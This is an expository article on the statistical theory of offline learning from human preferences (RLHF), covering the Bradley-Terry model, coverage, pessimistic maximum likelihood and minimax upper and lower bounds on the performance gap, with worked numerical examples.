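# How fast the performance gap shrinks in offline learning from human preferences: minimax rates and what practice shows

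## What is the performance gap, and what does a minimax rate say about it?

Offline learning from human preferences trains a system from a fixed record of human choices. People compare two candidate answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and an algorithm uses many such marks to work out how the system should answer. Developers of large language models use this approach under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the record is finite and people's choices are noisy, the trained system usually performs somewhat worse than the best one possible, and this shortfall is the performance gap. Statisticians study how quickly the gap can shrink as the number of comparisons, n, grows.

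### From comparisons to a policy

The pipeline starts with a language model that can already predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the rest into three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people wrote. They then collect comparisons between pairs of model-generated answers and use them to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Developers use comparisons because a person can often pick the better of two answers more easily than write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate.

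In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy that gives each possible response y to a prompt x some probability. A language model writes its response piece by piece, so one could treat each piece as a separate action. Most of the theory uses a simpler set-up called a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is a context, the whole response is one action, and each prompt is independent of the last. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) justify this set-up in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* by pointing to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, whose human labellers ranked responses based on the current prompt alone.

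*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, where the learner has only a dataset collected beforehand, from online RLHF, where it can gather new comparisons as the policy changes. An offline learner cannot collect comparisons for responses missing from that dataset. The compared responses typically come from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training, and a better policy may favour responses that the reference policy rarely produced.

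### What comparisons reveal about rewards

To learn from choices, the theory needs a link between choices and rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the true reward of response y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ beats y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%.

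Only the difference enters the formula. Add 10 to the reward of every response to some prompt and all the probabilities stay as they were, so no quantity of comparisons could detect the change. Comparisons therefore fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. They cannot show, for instance, whether the best answer to a medical question is worth more than the best answer to a request for a poem. For choosing responses this does no harm, since a policy only ever chooses among responses to the same prompt. The scale of the rewards is another matter. Doubling every reward would turn that 73% into 88%, which the data would reveal. (Some versions of the model add a temperature parameter that sets the scale; Zhu and colleagues fix it at 1.)

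The standard way to fit a reward model is maximum likelihood, which picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. The theory is simplest when the reward is linear, meaning r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, where φ turns a prompt x and response y into a list of d numbers and θ holds the d weights to learn. Fitting θ is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In a language model, φ can come from the network's final hidden state, and d is large. Liu and colleagues list 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Zhu and colleagues hold φ fixed and learn only θ. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since InstructGPT's training could also change the features.

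All of this assumes realisability, which means that the true reward belongs to the class of functions the learner searches. In the linear case, some θ must reproduce the true rewards exactly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so the matching assumption is that the learner can represent the target policy. If realisability fails, part of the gap may remain however large n becomes.

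### The performance gap

Write V(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π, averaged over prompts and over the responses that π produces. The performance gap is

Gap(π) = max V(π′) − V(π),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. For a policy that always gives the same response to a given prompt, this is the average over prompts of the best available reward minus the reward of the chosen response. The unknown constant for each prompt cancels. Papers also call the quantity suboptimality or simple regret.

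The performance gap differs from the reward model's error. A reward model can score most responses inaccurately and still rank the best one first, in which case the gap is zero. It can also be accurate on almost every response but score one poor response far too highly, and the policy then selects that response.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, whose true rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0. A policy that always picks the first has no gap. Always picking the second gives a gap of 0.2, and always picking the third gives a gap of 1.0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the first response to the second only σ(0.2), or about 55%, of the time. If the learner chooses between those two by majority over 100 comparisons, it picks the second about one time in six (with ties split evenly), so the expected gap from this mistake is about 0.03. With 400 comparisons, the mistake happens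 about 2% of the time. The third response is easier to rule out because it loses to the first 73% of the time.

That last remark assumes that the data contain the third response. If there are thousands of comparisons between the first two responses but only one between the first and the third, the third wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, a greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward, will choose it and lose 1.0. More comparisons between the first two responses don't prevent this. Pessimism, a common defence, scores each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data.

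Coverage describes how well the data represent the responses that a policy would choose. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measures it by dividing how often the best policy would take an action by how often the data contain that action, and taking the largest such ratio over all actions. With one prompt and one best response, this coefficient C is 1 if the data consist entirely of that response and 100 if it makes up 1% of them. About n/C of the n samples then carry direct information about the best response. Definitions vary between papers. Some theorems require good coverage only for the policy the learner is compared with, while others require it for every policy the learner might output.

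### The regularised gap

In practice developers rarely maximise the estimated reward outright, because a policy that moves far from the reference policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. They subtract a penalty instead. With π_ref for the reference policy, the regularised value is

V_η(π) = V(π) − (1/η) · E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that π_ref considers unlikely. A larger η means a weaker penalty. The regularised gap is the same kind of difference as before, with V_η in place of V:

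Regularised gap(π) = max V_η(π′) − V_η(π).

The best policy under this criterion gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(η r(x, y)). Compared with the reference policy, it makes high-reward responses more likely but still gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce. DPO inverts this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

The two gaps can differ substantially. In the three-response example, if the reference policy chooses uniformly and η = 1, the regularised optimum picks the responses with probabilities of about 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. Its regularised gap is zero by definition, but its ordinary performance gap is 0.24, which is worse than always giving the second-best response. At η = 10, the ordinary gap of the regularised optimum falls to about 0.02. A guarantee on the regularised gap is about closeness to the regularised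 optimum, so two papers that both report a "suboptimality" bound may be bounding different gaps.

### Minimax risk

A method, for this purpose, is any rule that turns n comparisons into a policy. How good can the best method be? On a single known problem the answer is trivial: a rule that ignores the data and always outputs the right policy for that problem has no gap there. The theory rules this out by judging each method on a whole class of problems, for example all those with a linear reward in d dimensions and coverage no worse than some limit. The minimax risk is

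min over methods of (max over problems in the class of the expected gap after n comparisons).

A method's score is its performance gap on the problem where it does worst, and the minimax risk is the lowest score any method can achieve. The minimax rate is how fast this risk falls as n grows. The definition allows methods unlimited computing time, so any limit it implies comes from a lack of information, not of computing power.

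Theorists bound the minimax risk in problems like these from above and below rather than computing it exactly. To prove an upper bound, they show that one method's gap stays below some level on every problem in the class. To prove a lower bound, they show that every possible method has a gap above some level on at least one problem. If the two levels shrink at the same speed, that speed is the minimax rate. Zhu and colleagues prove both bounds for linear rewards with bounded coverage. They show that, with high probability, a pessimistic version of maximum likelihood has a gap of at most a constant times √(d/n). They also show that no method can keep its gap below a smaller constant times √(d/n) on all such problems, once n is large enough relative to d and the coverage.

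Some lower bounds give the minimum number of samples a learner needs but not how fast the error falls beyond that number. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes earlier proofs that this minimum is roughly equal to the coverage coefficient, because with fewer samples the reference policy may never produce the best response. The paper adds a worst-case rate in n for any purely offline method, including its dependence on coverage and dimension.

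### How to read a rate

The exponent on n translates directly into a data bill.

| Rate | Data needed to halve the gap | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| n^(−1) | 2 times as much | 10 times as much |

Papers often express the rate as a sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed to guarantee a gap of at most ε. A rate of n^(−1/2) corresponds to a sample complexity of order 1/ε², and a rate of n^(−1) corresponds to order 1/ε.

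Order notation drops constant factors, and a common variant, written with a tilde, also drops logarithms. These omitted terms can matter as much as the exponent. A bound of 100/n falls faster than a bound of 1/√n, but it is larger until n reaches 10,000. The constants can also be large. The upper bound of Zhu and colleagues contains the factor 2 + e^M + e^(−M), where M caps the size of any reward. The factor is about 5 when M is 1, about 150 when M is 5 and about 22,000 when M is 10. At a rate of n^(−1/2), the data needed for a given guarantee grow with the square of that factor.

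The dimension d also matters when interpreting a rate. Chen and colleagues criticise older analyses in reinforcement learning for letting the sample size go to infinity while holding everything else fixed, which hides the bottleneck when the problem is huge. With LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features, bringing √(d/n) down to 0.1 takes 409,600 comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

A minimax rate also describes the worst problem in its class. A particular problem may be much easier, and a method with the optimal rate may not be the best choice for it. Chi and colleagues caution that many provably optimal algorithms rest on idealised assumptions, and that practitioners often get better results from methods with weaker guarantees.

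Under the minimax criterion, the worst problem can also change with n. In the example above, going from 100 comparisons of the top two responses to 400 cut the expected loss from about 0.03 to below 0.005, far more than the halving that an n^(−1/2) rate would give, because the reward difference stayed at 0.2 while the noise shrank. But the worst problem for 400 comparisons can have a smaller reward difference, such as 0.1. The learner then errs about one time in six, as it did with 100 comparisons and a difference of 0.2, but each error lowers the reward by 0.1 instead of 0.2, so the expected loss is half as large.

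## How fast does the gap shrink when the reward is linear?

Zhu and colleagues proved a √(d/n) bound on the gap for a pessimistic learner, with a factor that depends on how well the data cover the best policy. They also found a problem in which a greedy learner's expected gap stays above a fixed positive level no matter how many comparisons it has. Both results build on earlier work on ranking, where accuracy depends on which items people compare.

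### Which pairs people compare

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied d items, each with an unknown quality score. The chance that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores, and the Bradley-Terry model is a special case. The data form a graph, with a link between any two items that people compared. The graph has to be connected, because otherwise no amount of data could relate the scores in one part to those in another.

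Suppose there are 101 items of nearly equal quality and a budget of 10,000 comparisons. Comparing two items 100 times gives an estimate of their score difference with a standard error of about 0.2. In one design, a single hub item is compared 100 times with each of the others. The estimated difference between two non-hub items combines two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.28. In another design, the items form a chain, and each is compared only with its neighbours, 100 times per pair. The estimated difference between the first and last items is the sum of 100 such estimates, so its standard error is about 2.

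Shah and colleagues proved that the squared error, summed over all items, is of order d²/n for the hub design or when people compare all pairs equally often. In the worst case, it is at least of order d³/n for the chain and for two groups of items with many comparisons inside each group but only one pair linking them.

Another measure of error doesn't depend on the graph. It is the squared error in the estimated score difference, averaged over the pairs that people compared. In both designs above, this average is about 0.04, since every link has a standard error of 0.2. Shah and colleagues proved that it is of order d/n for any connected graph, and that no method can improve on that order. They also found that using numeric ratings instead of comparisons would change only the constant factors.

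### From item scores to a linear reward

Zhu and colleagues carried this analysis over to responses with features. For a comparison of y₁ and y₂ on prompt x, let z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) be the difference in features. If θ* holds the true weights, y₁ wins with probability σ(⟨θ*, z⟩), so the comparison carries information about θ* only in the direction z. The data covariance matrix collects these directions:

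Σ = (z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ) / n.

For any direction u in feature space, uᵀΣu is the average squared difference between the compared responses along u. If one feature is response length and people only compare responses of equal length, Σ is zero in that direction and the data contain no information about how length affects the reward. When each response is a separate item with its own score, Σ reduces to the matrix that Shah and colleagues use to describe their graph.

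Σ also defines a way to measure error, ‖u‖_Σ = √(uᵀΣu). If θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate, then ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ is the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward differences over the compared pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (c/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where c is a fixed constant and γ is a number that gets smaller as the reward range grows. (If Σ has no inverse, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it, which adds a small term to the bound.)

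The proof compares the fitting loss at θ̂ and at θ*. The loss is no higher at θ̂, because θ̂ minimises it. But the loss curves upward around θ*, with curvature of at least γ as measured by Σ, so moving away from θ* by Δ raises it by about γ‖Δ‖²_Σ. Only noise can offset this rise. Each comparison adds an independent error with mean zero to the slope of the loss at θ*. After averaging, the squared slope is at most about 1/n in each of d directions, or d/n in total, so noise can lower the loss by at most about √(d/n) · ‖Δ‖_Σ. The rise can't exceed this reduction, so ‖Δ‖_Σ is at most of order √(d/n)/γ.

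This controls the error on pairs like those in the data, but a policy may choose responses that differ from them. For a general direction u, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|⟨θ̂ − θ*, u⟩| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ · ‖u‖_Σ⁻¹, where ‖u‖_Σ⁻¹ = √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

The last factor is large when the compared responses differ little along u, and it serves as the coverage coefficient in this setting.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

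The vector u(π) is the average, over prompts, of the features of the responses that policy π picks. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm has three steps.

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood. Keep every θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ ≤ f, where f is the error bound above. This confidence set contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Score each policy by the lowest value that any θ in the set gives it. The minimum has a closed form, Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, u(π) − v⟩ − f · ‖u(π) − v‖_Σ⁻¹, which is the estimated value minus a penalty for poor coverage. The fixed vector v is a reference point.
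3. Output the policy π̂ with the highest score.

The guarantee takes only a few lines. Let J(π) = ⟨θ*, u(π) − v⟩, which is the true value of π apart from a constant that is the same for every policy. With π* as the best policy, the performance gap splits into three parts:

Gap(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The third is at most zero because Ĵ takes the minimum over a set that includes θ*, so it can't exceed the true value. That leaves the first bracket, the amount by which the algorithm underrates the best policy. The estimate can be too low by f times the coverage factor, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. So

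Gap(π̂) ≤ (2c/γ) · ‖u(π*) − v‖_Σ⁻¹ · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

The coverage factor involves only π*. The data need not cover bad policies, because the penalty keeps the algorithm from choosing them. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so the learner also competes with any good policy the data cover.

A greedy learner maximizes the estimated value without the penalty. The second bracket is still at most zero, but the third can be large, because overestimating a policy's value makes the learner more likely to choose it. If the data cover every policy well, the first and third brackets are both small, and the greedy policy also achieves the √(d/n) rate.

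The vector v is needed because comparisons only provide information about differences between responses. Zhu and colleagues give the example of one prompt with two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The features differ by (0, 1), so comparisons provide information about the second weight but not the first. Without v, each response's penalty would include the unlimited uncertainty about the first weight, even though that weight affects both responses equally and so doesn't affect the choice. Subtracting v = (1, 0) changes the features to (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coverage factor is then at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

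### A worked example

In this example, rewards for responses to one prompt are measured relative to a baseline response. People have compared a rare response with the baseline 100 times and preferred it 62 times, which gives an estimated reward of about 0.5. They have compared a common response with the baseline 9,900 times and preferred it about 60% of the time, which gives an estimated reward of 0.4.

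| | Rare response | Common response |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with the baseline | 100 | 9,900 |
| Estimated reward | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Coverage factor | 10 | 1 |
| Standard error | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Estimate minus two standard errors | 0.1 | 0.36 |

A greedy learner picks the rare response, while a pessimistic one picks the common response. With one feature for each response, Σ is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 0.99, so the coverage factor is 1/√0.01 = 10 for the rare response and 1/√0.99 ≈ 1 for the common one. The rare response has a coverage coefficient C of 100, so its coverage factor is √C and the bound has the form √(Cd/n).

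The pessimistic choice loses 0.1 if the rare response really is worth 0.5. The argument for pessimism is stronger when there are many rare responses. Suppose there were 100, each with 100 comparisons and as good as the baseline. The highest of their estimates would typically be about 0.5 by chance. A greedy learner would choose that response and lose 0.4 compared with the common one.

### A problem where the greedy policy does not improve

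Zhu and colleagues turned this weakness into a theorem with a problem that has one prompt and four responses. The true weights are −1 and 0.1. (A third feature in the original is zero for all four responses, so the table leaves it out.)

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 with y₂ |
| y₂ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with y₁, one with y₃ |
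| y₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | one with y₂ |
| y₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Both y₁ and y₂ have the first feature, so it cancels in the n − 1 comparisons between them, which give information only about the second weight. The data's only information about the first weight comes from the single comparison between y₂ and y₃. The worse response, y₂, wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive, and y₁ or y₂ gets the highest estimated reward. The greedy policy then picks one of them and gets a reward at least 1.0 lower than y₄'s.

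The 27% chance does not depend on n, so the expected gap of the greedy policy is about 0.27 when n is large. The proof discards some of the unlucky cases, and the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1.

The pessimistic learner does well on the same data. Although y₄ never appears in a comparison, it differs from y₃ exactly as y₁ differs from y₂, so its coverage factor is close to 1. The factor for y₁ is about √n, which cancels the 1/√n in the error bound, so the penalty on y₁ never shrinks. The features of y₃ are all zero, so it has a score of zero and no penalty. At first the learner picks y₃ and loses 0.1. It switches to y₄ once the penalty on y₄ drops below 0.1, which takes roughly 1,600 comparisons if the penalty is two standard errors. The general theorem bounds the learner's gap by a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

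Zhu and colleagues also simulated this problem for n between 10 and 500, with 100 runs at each sample size. The error of the fitted reward, as measured by Σ, fell as n grew, but the greedy policy still performed poorly. The pessimistic policy's performance gap fell towards zero.

The construction has limited practical meaning because the comparison that matters, y₂ with y₃, makes up a share 1/n of the data and so becomes rarer as the dataset grows. If that share were fixed at 1%, the greedy learner would eventually get the first weight right and choose y₄. The theorem still rules out any guarantee for greedy policies that relies only on good coverage of the best policy.

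### Rankings of several responses

InstructGPT's labellers ranked several responses at a time instead of choosing between two. The Plackett-Luce model, the usual one for such data, treats a ranking of K responses as a series of choices. The person picks each response as the best with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, then chooses among the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. For three responses with rewards 1.0, 0.8 and 0, the order from highest to lowest reward has a probability of about 0.46 × 0.69, or 32%. With K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

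One can fit the reward to the probability of the whole ranking, or split the ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, as InstructGPT's developers did. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods have the √(d/n) rate when combined with pessimism. Here n is the number of rankings, so a ranking of nine responses counts once even though it contains 36 pairs.

Their bound for the whole-ranking method has an extra factor of K², but they think this comes from a loose proof. As n grows, whole-ranking estimates have the smaller variance. In simulations with three features, the whole-ranking method had lower error at both K = 4 and K = 9, and its advantage was bigger at K = 9.

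Shah and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for data in which people pick their favourite of m items. Changing m affects the constants in the error but not how the error depends on d and n. Their result applies to small m, and they cite advice from psychology to offer people no more than seven options.

### Rewards that are not linear

Zhu and colleagues extended their error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the result contains a term that doesn't vanish as n grows. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this term by building the confidence set differently. Their learner finds the most likely reward function in a class, such as a set of neural networks, and keeps every function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed tolerance of the best. It then scores each policy by its lowest advantage over a reference distribution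 under any of the remaining functions. The reference distribution serves the same purpose as v, and Zhan and colleagues recommend using one that generated the data.

Their bound on the gap is

c · κ · C_r · √(log(N/δ) / n).

N measures the size of the reward class and is roughly the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within 1/n. For a linear class, log N is about d times a logarithm, so the bound matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. The constant κ grows with the reward range, just as 1/γ does above.

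C_r is a coverage coefficient adapted to the class. Each candidate function has a ratio, which is its average error on the reward difference between the target policy and the reference distribution, divided by its root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. C_r is the largest such ratio. It is large when some function in the class fits the comparisons well but has a large error on that reward difference. It is zero when the target policy is the reference, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the one that generated the reference data.

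The drawback is that searching for the policy with the best worst-case score is computationally hard in general, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search with a game that alternates between two updates. One changes the reward function to make the current policy look worse relative to the data, with a penalty for straying from the fitted reward. The other changes the policy to raise its score. They proved a sample-complexity bound for this method without an explicit confidence set, and it performed about as well as the leading alternatives in simulated control tasks.

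### Comparisons of whole trajectories

In many problems, a person compares two trajectories, each a sequence of H states and actions, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. Zhu and colleagues handle this case by summing the features along each trajectory. The √(d/n) rate still holds if the learner knows how actions lead from one state to the next, but 1/γ grows exponentially with H.

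Coverage becomes more of a problem. One can measure it per step, by comparing how often each action in each state occurs under the target policy and in the data, or per trajectory, by making the same comparison for complete sequences. Zhan and colleagues show that when the per-step coefficient is C, the per-trajectory coefficient can be C^H, which is about a million for C = 2 and H = 20.

There are also two proven lower bounds on the gap. If we know only that the per-trajectory coefficient is at most C, no method can guarantee a gap below the order of √((C − 1)/n) once n is large. If only the per-step coefficient is bounded, there are problems where the gap never falls below a positive constant, however many comparisons there are, even when the reward adds up over steps.

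A two-step example shows how that can happen. At each step the options are A and B, and the data contain only the trajectories AA and BB, in equal numbers. Each option appears half the time at each step, so the per-step coefficient for any policy is at most 2. Suppose AA and BB each earn a total reward of 1. A might be worth 1 at the first step and B worth 1 at the second, so AB earns 2 and BA earns nothing, or it might be the other way round. The comparisons look the same in both cases, so no method can guarantee an expected gap below 1.

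In this example, the second choice depends on the first in a way that the state does not record. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, assume instead that the data come from a policy that depends only on the current state. Such a policy would sometimes produce AB and BA as well. They prove that per-step coverage is then enough, up to a factor polynomial in H, and extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons and to DPO.

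Ren and Xie (2026) sharpened this in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* If each trajectory has one numeric label and each step's reward is at most 1, a pessimistic method has a gap of order H²√(C/n), where C is the per-step coefficient for the best policy alone. No method can beat order H²/√n, even when C is at most 2. The upper bound also holds for comparisons, with extra constants from the preference model. Rewards that do not add up over the steps can be much harder to learn from. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^H labelled trajectories. For some other ways of combining the steps, Ren and Xie prove that a number polynomial in H is enough if differences in the per-step rewards show up clearly in both the overall outcome and the learner's step-by-step value estimates.

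These improvements help little when each token of a language model's response counts as a step. The state is then all the text so far, so the last state and action together make up the complete response. Per-step coverage therefore includes coverage of whole responses, and the exponential improvement disappears.

### A limited set of prompts

The bounds for single-step problems assume that the policy search is exact and that the learner can average over the true distribution of prompts. In practice, the learner trains on a finite set of prompts with a gradient method. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the resulting error in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They assume that the learner knows the true reward of every response, so n is the number of prompts and human comparisons add no noise. For a linear reward, they bound the regularised gap by a term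 of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithms, with no explicit dependence on d.

The bound does not depend explicitly on d, but it relies on a strong coverage assumption. The features of every possible response must lie within the directions that the training prompts cover, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The constant in the bound also depends on how unevenly the training data cover those directions, and this can get worse as the dimension grows. If the prompts cover all directions, training to the optimum recovers θ* exactly with high probability once n passes a threshold roughly proportional to d. Exact recovery would be impossible with a finite number of noisy comparisons.

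Li and colleagues also bound the gap after T steps of training. Gradient ascent adds a term of order T^(−1/4), and stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt at a time, adds one of order T^(−1/8). Shrinking these terms to n^(−1/2) takes n² steps for gradient ascent and n⁴ for the stochastic version. With 10,000 prompts, that is 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps, and the second number is far too large for the stochastic bound to be a practical guide. Their simulations with 24 and 32 features agreed with the n^(−1/2) rate. When a system has to learn its rewards from comparisons, the error from limited prompts adds to the √(d/n) error in the reward.

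## Why can no method beat this rate, and where do the bounds fail to meet?

A pessimistic learner achieves a gap of order √(d/n). A proof that this is the best possible rate must cover every algorithm. The usual approach is to find problems that produce almost the same data but require different policies, so a learner that does well on one of them must do badly on another.

### Two problems that look alike

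Suppose there are n comparisons between two responses, A and B, to one prompt. In one problem, A's reward is higher by Δ, and A wins each comparison with probability p = σ(Δ). In the other, B's reward is higher by Δ, and A wins with probability 1 − p. A win for A is therefore p/(1 − p) = e^Δ times as likely in the first problem as in the second, and a win for B is e^(−Δ) times as likely.

KL divergence, which measured the distance between policies earlier, also measures how easily data can tell two problems apart. For one label it is the average log of this likelihood ratio:

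pΔ − (1 − p)Δ = (2p − 1)Δ = Δ · tanh(Δ/2) ≤ Δ²/2.

The labels are independent, so their divergences add up to at most nΔ²/2.

The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality turns this into a bound on mistakes. For any two probability distributions P and Q and any event E,

P(E) + Q(not E) ≥ ½ · exp(−KL(P ‖ Q)).

Let E be the event that the learner picks B. That is a mistake if A is better, and picking A is a mistake if B is better. The two chances of a mistake add up to at least ½ · exp(−nΔ²/2), so one of them is at least half of that. A mistake costs Δ, so on one of the two problems

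expected gap ≥ (Δ/4) · exp(−nΔ²/2).

This holds for every Δ. The most useful choice is Δ = 1/√n, which gives a bound of about 0.15/√n, or 0.0015 with 10,000 comparisons.

No rule does better on this pair of problems than picking the response that won more often, so one can also calculate the losses directly. This is how that rule does with 10,000 comparisons:

| Reward difference Δ | Chance that the better response wins one comparison | Chance of picking the worse response | Expected gap |
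|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.03% | 48% | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 31% | 0.0031 |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 0.6% | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | less than one in a million | almost 0 |

Very small differences are hard to detect, but missing them adds little to the performance gap, and large ones are easy to detect. The worst case is a difference of about 1.5/√n, where the expected gap is about 0.34/√n. The general inequality is therefore loose by a little more than a factor of 2, but it has the right dependence on n.

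Poor coverage makes the bound larger. Suppose only one comparison in 100 is between A and B, and the rest involve responses whose rewards are the same in both problems. The other labels add no divergence, so the total is at most nΔ²/200. The best choice of Δ is then ten times larger, and so is the bound, which becomes 0.015 at n = 10,000. In general, if one comparison in C is informative, the bound is 0.15 · √(C/n).

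### From one choice to d choices

The dimension d matters when the learner must make many such choices at once. If there are S prompts, each with its own pair of responses and its own feature, then d = S. At each prompt, either response may be better by Δ, regardless of the other prompts, so there are 2^S possible problems. Each prompt gets n/S of the comparisons, and its labels carry no information about the other prompts.

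Assouad's lemma extends the two-response argument to this case. Choose one of the 2^S problems at random. For any given prompt, sort the problems into pairs that differ only at that prompt. The argument above applies to each pair, with n/S comparisons instead of n, so the learner's average chance of a mistake there is at least ¼ · exp(−nΔ²/(2S)). The performance gap is the average loss over prompts, so its average over the random choice of problem is at least

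(Δ/4) · exp(−nΔ²/(2S)).

The worst problem is at least as bad as the average one, so setting Δ = √(S/n) gives a lower bound of 0.15 · √(d/n). For example, with 100 prompts and 10,000 comparisons, each prompt gets 100 comparisons and the bound is 0.015, ten times the bound for a single prompt with the same total.

In this construction, d is the number of unrelated questions that the learner has to answer from the data. If the prompts shared features, labels for one prompt would help with another, and the same number of comparisons would give more accurate answers.

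Fano's method reaches the dimension by another route. Instead of many two-way choices, the learner faces a single choice among M candidates. If I is the information that the data carry about which candidate is the true one, then Fano's inequality gives

P(wrong candidate) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log M.

The mutual information I is at most the divergence between two candidates' data distributions, averaged over pairs of candidates. To bound the estimation error, one picks a packing, which is a set of candidate weight vectors at least a distance s apart. An estimate less than s/2 from the true vector would identify the right candidate, so whenever identification fails, the error is at least s/2.

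In d dimensions, a packing can contain M candidates with log M proportional to d. To single one out, the data must then carry information of order d. Two weight vectors θ and θ′ produce Bradley-Terry data whose divergence is at most n‖θ − θ′‖²_Σ/8, so a learner will often fail if the squared distances between candidates are a small multiple of d/n. Shah and colleagues proved their d/n lower bound on squared error this way. The main difficulty was building a packing for the distance defined by the comparison graph.

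Assouad's lemma suits losses that add up over separate choices, such as the performance gap, which adds up over prompts. Fano's inequality works with any measure of distance.

### The lower bound for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues used Assouad's lemma for their lower bound. Their class contains all problems with a linear reward in which the coverage factor of the best policy, ‖u(π*)‖_Σ⁻¹, is at most Λ. If d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least a constant times dΛ², then for some choice of features every method has a gap of at least

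c · Λ · √(d/n)

on some problem in the class, where c is a fixed constant. The pessimistic learner's upper bound depends on Λ, d and n in the same way.

The construction has S = d/3 prompts with three responses each. All the comparisons are with y₃, and each prompt has one of two versions:

| Response | Reward in the version where y₂ is best | Reward in the version where y₁ is best | Share of the prompt's comparisons |
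|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1/d | 1/d + 2Δ | 2/Λ² |
| y₂ | 1/d + Δ | 1/d + Δ | 1 − 2/Λ² |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | appears in all of them |

Only the comparisons of y₁ with y₃ help tell the versions apart, and each prompt has 2n/(SΛ²) of them. Each has a divergence of at most Δ²/2, as in the two-response problem, and a wrong choice between y₁ and y₂ again loses Δ. The bound for the average prompt is therefore (Δ/4) · exp(−nΔ²/(SΛ²)). Choosing Δ to maximize this gives about 0.11 · Λ√(S/n), or 0.06 · Λ√(d/n). Since y₁ appears in one comparison out of Λ²/2, the coverage coefficient C is Λ²/2, and the bound is again 0.15 · √(CS/n).

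The condition on n keeps Δ from growing too large, since with very little data the reward range limits the gap instead. The published proof needs more data than the theorem states. It keeps the length of the weight vector below 1 by requiring Δ < 1/(6d), which means n must exceed roughly 12d³Λ². Capping the individual rewards instead of the length of the weight vector fixes this, because Δ then only has to stay below a constant, and n of order dΛ² is enough.

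A bigger limitation is that the theorem holds only "for some choice of features". The construction gives every prompt its own features, so nothing learned about one prompt helps with another. A language model's features overlap heavily between prompts, and the theorem does not rule out faster learning in that case.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) later used this result as the lower bound for RLHF with linear rewards when comparing RLHF with DPO.

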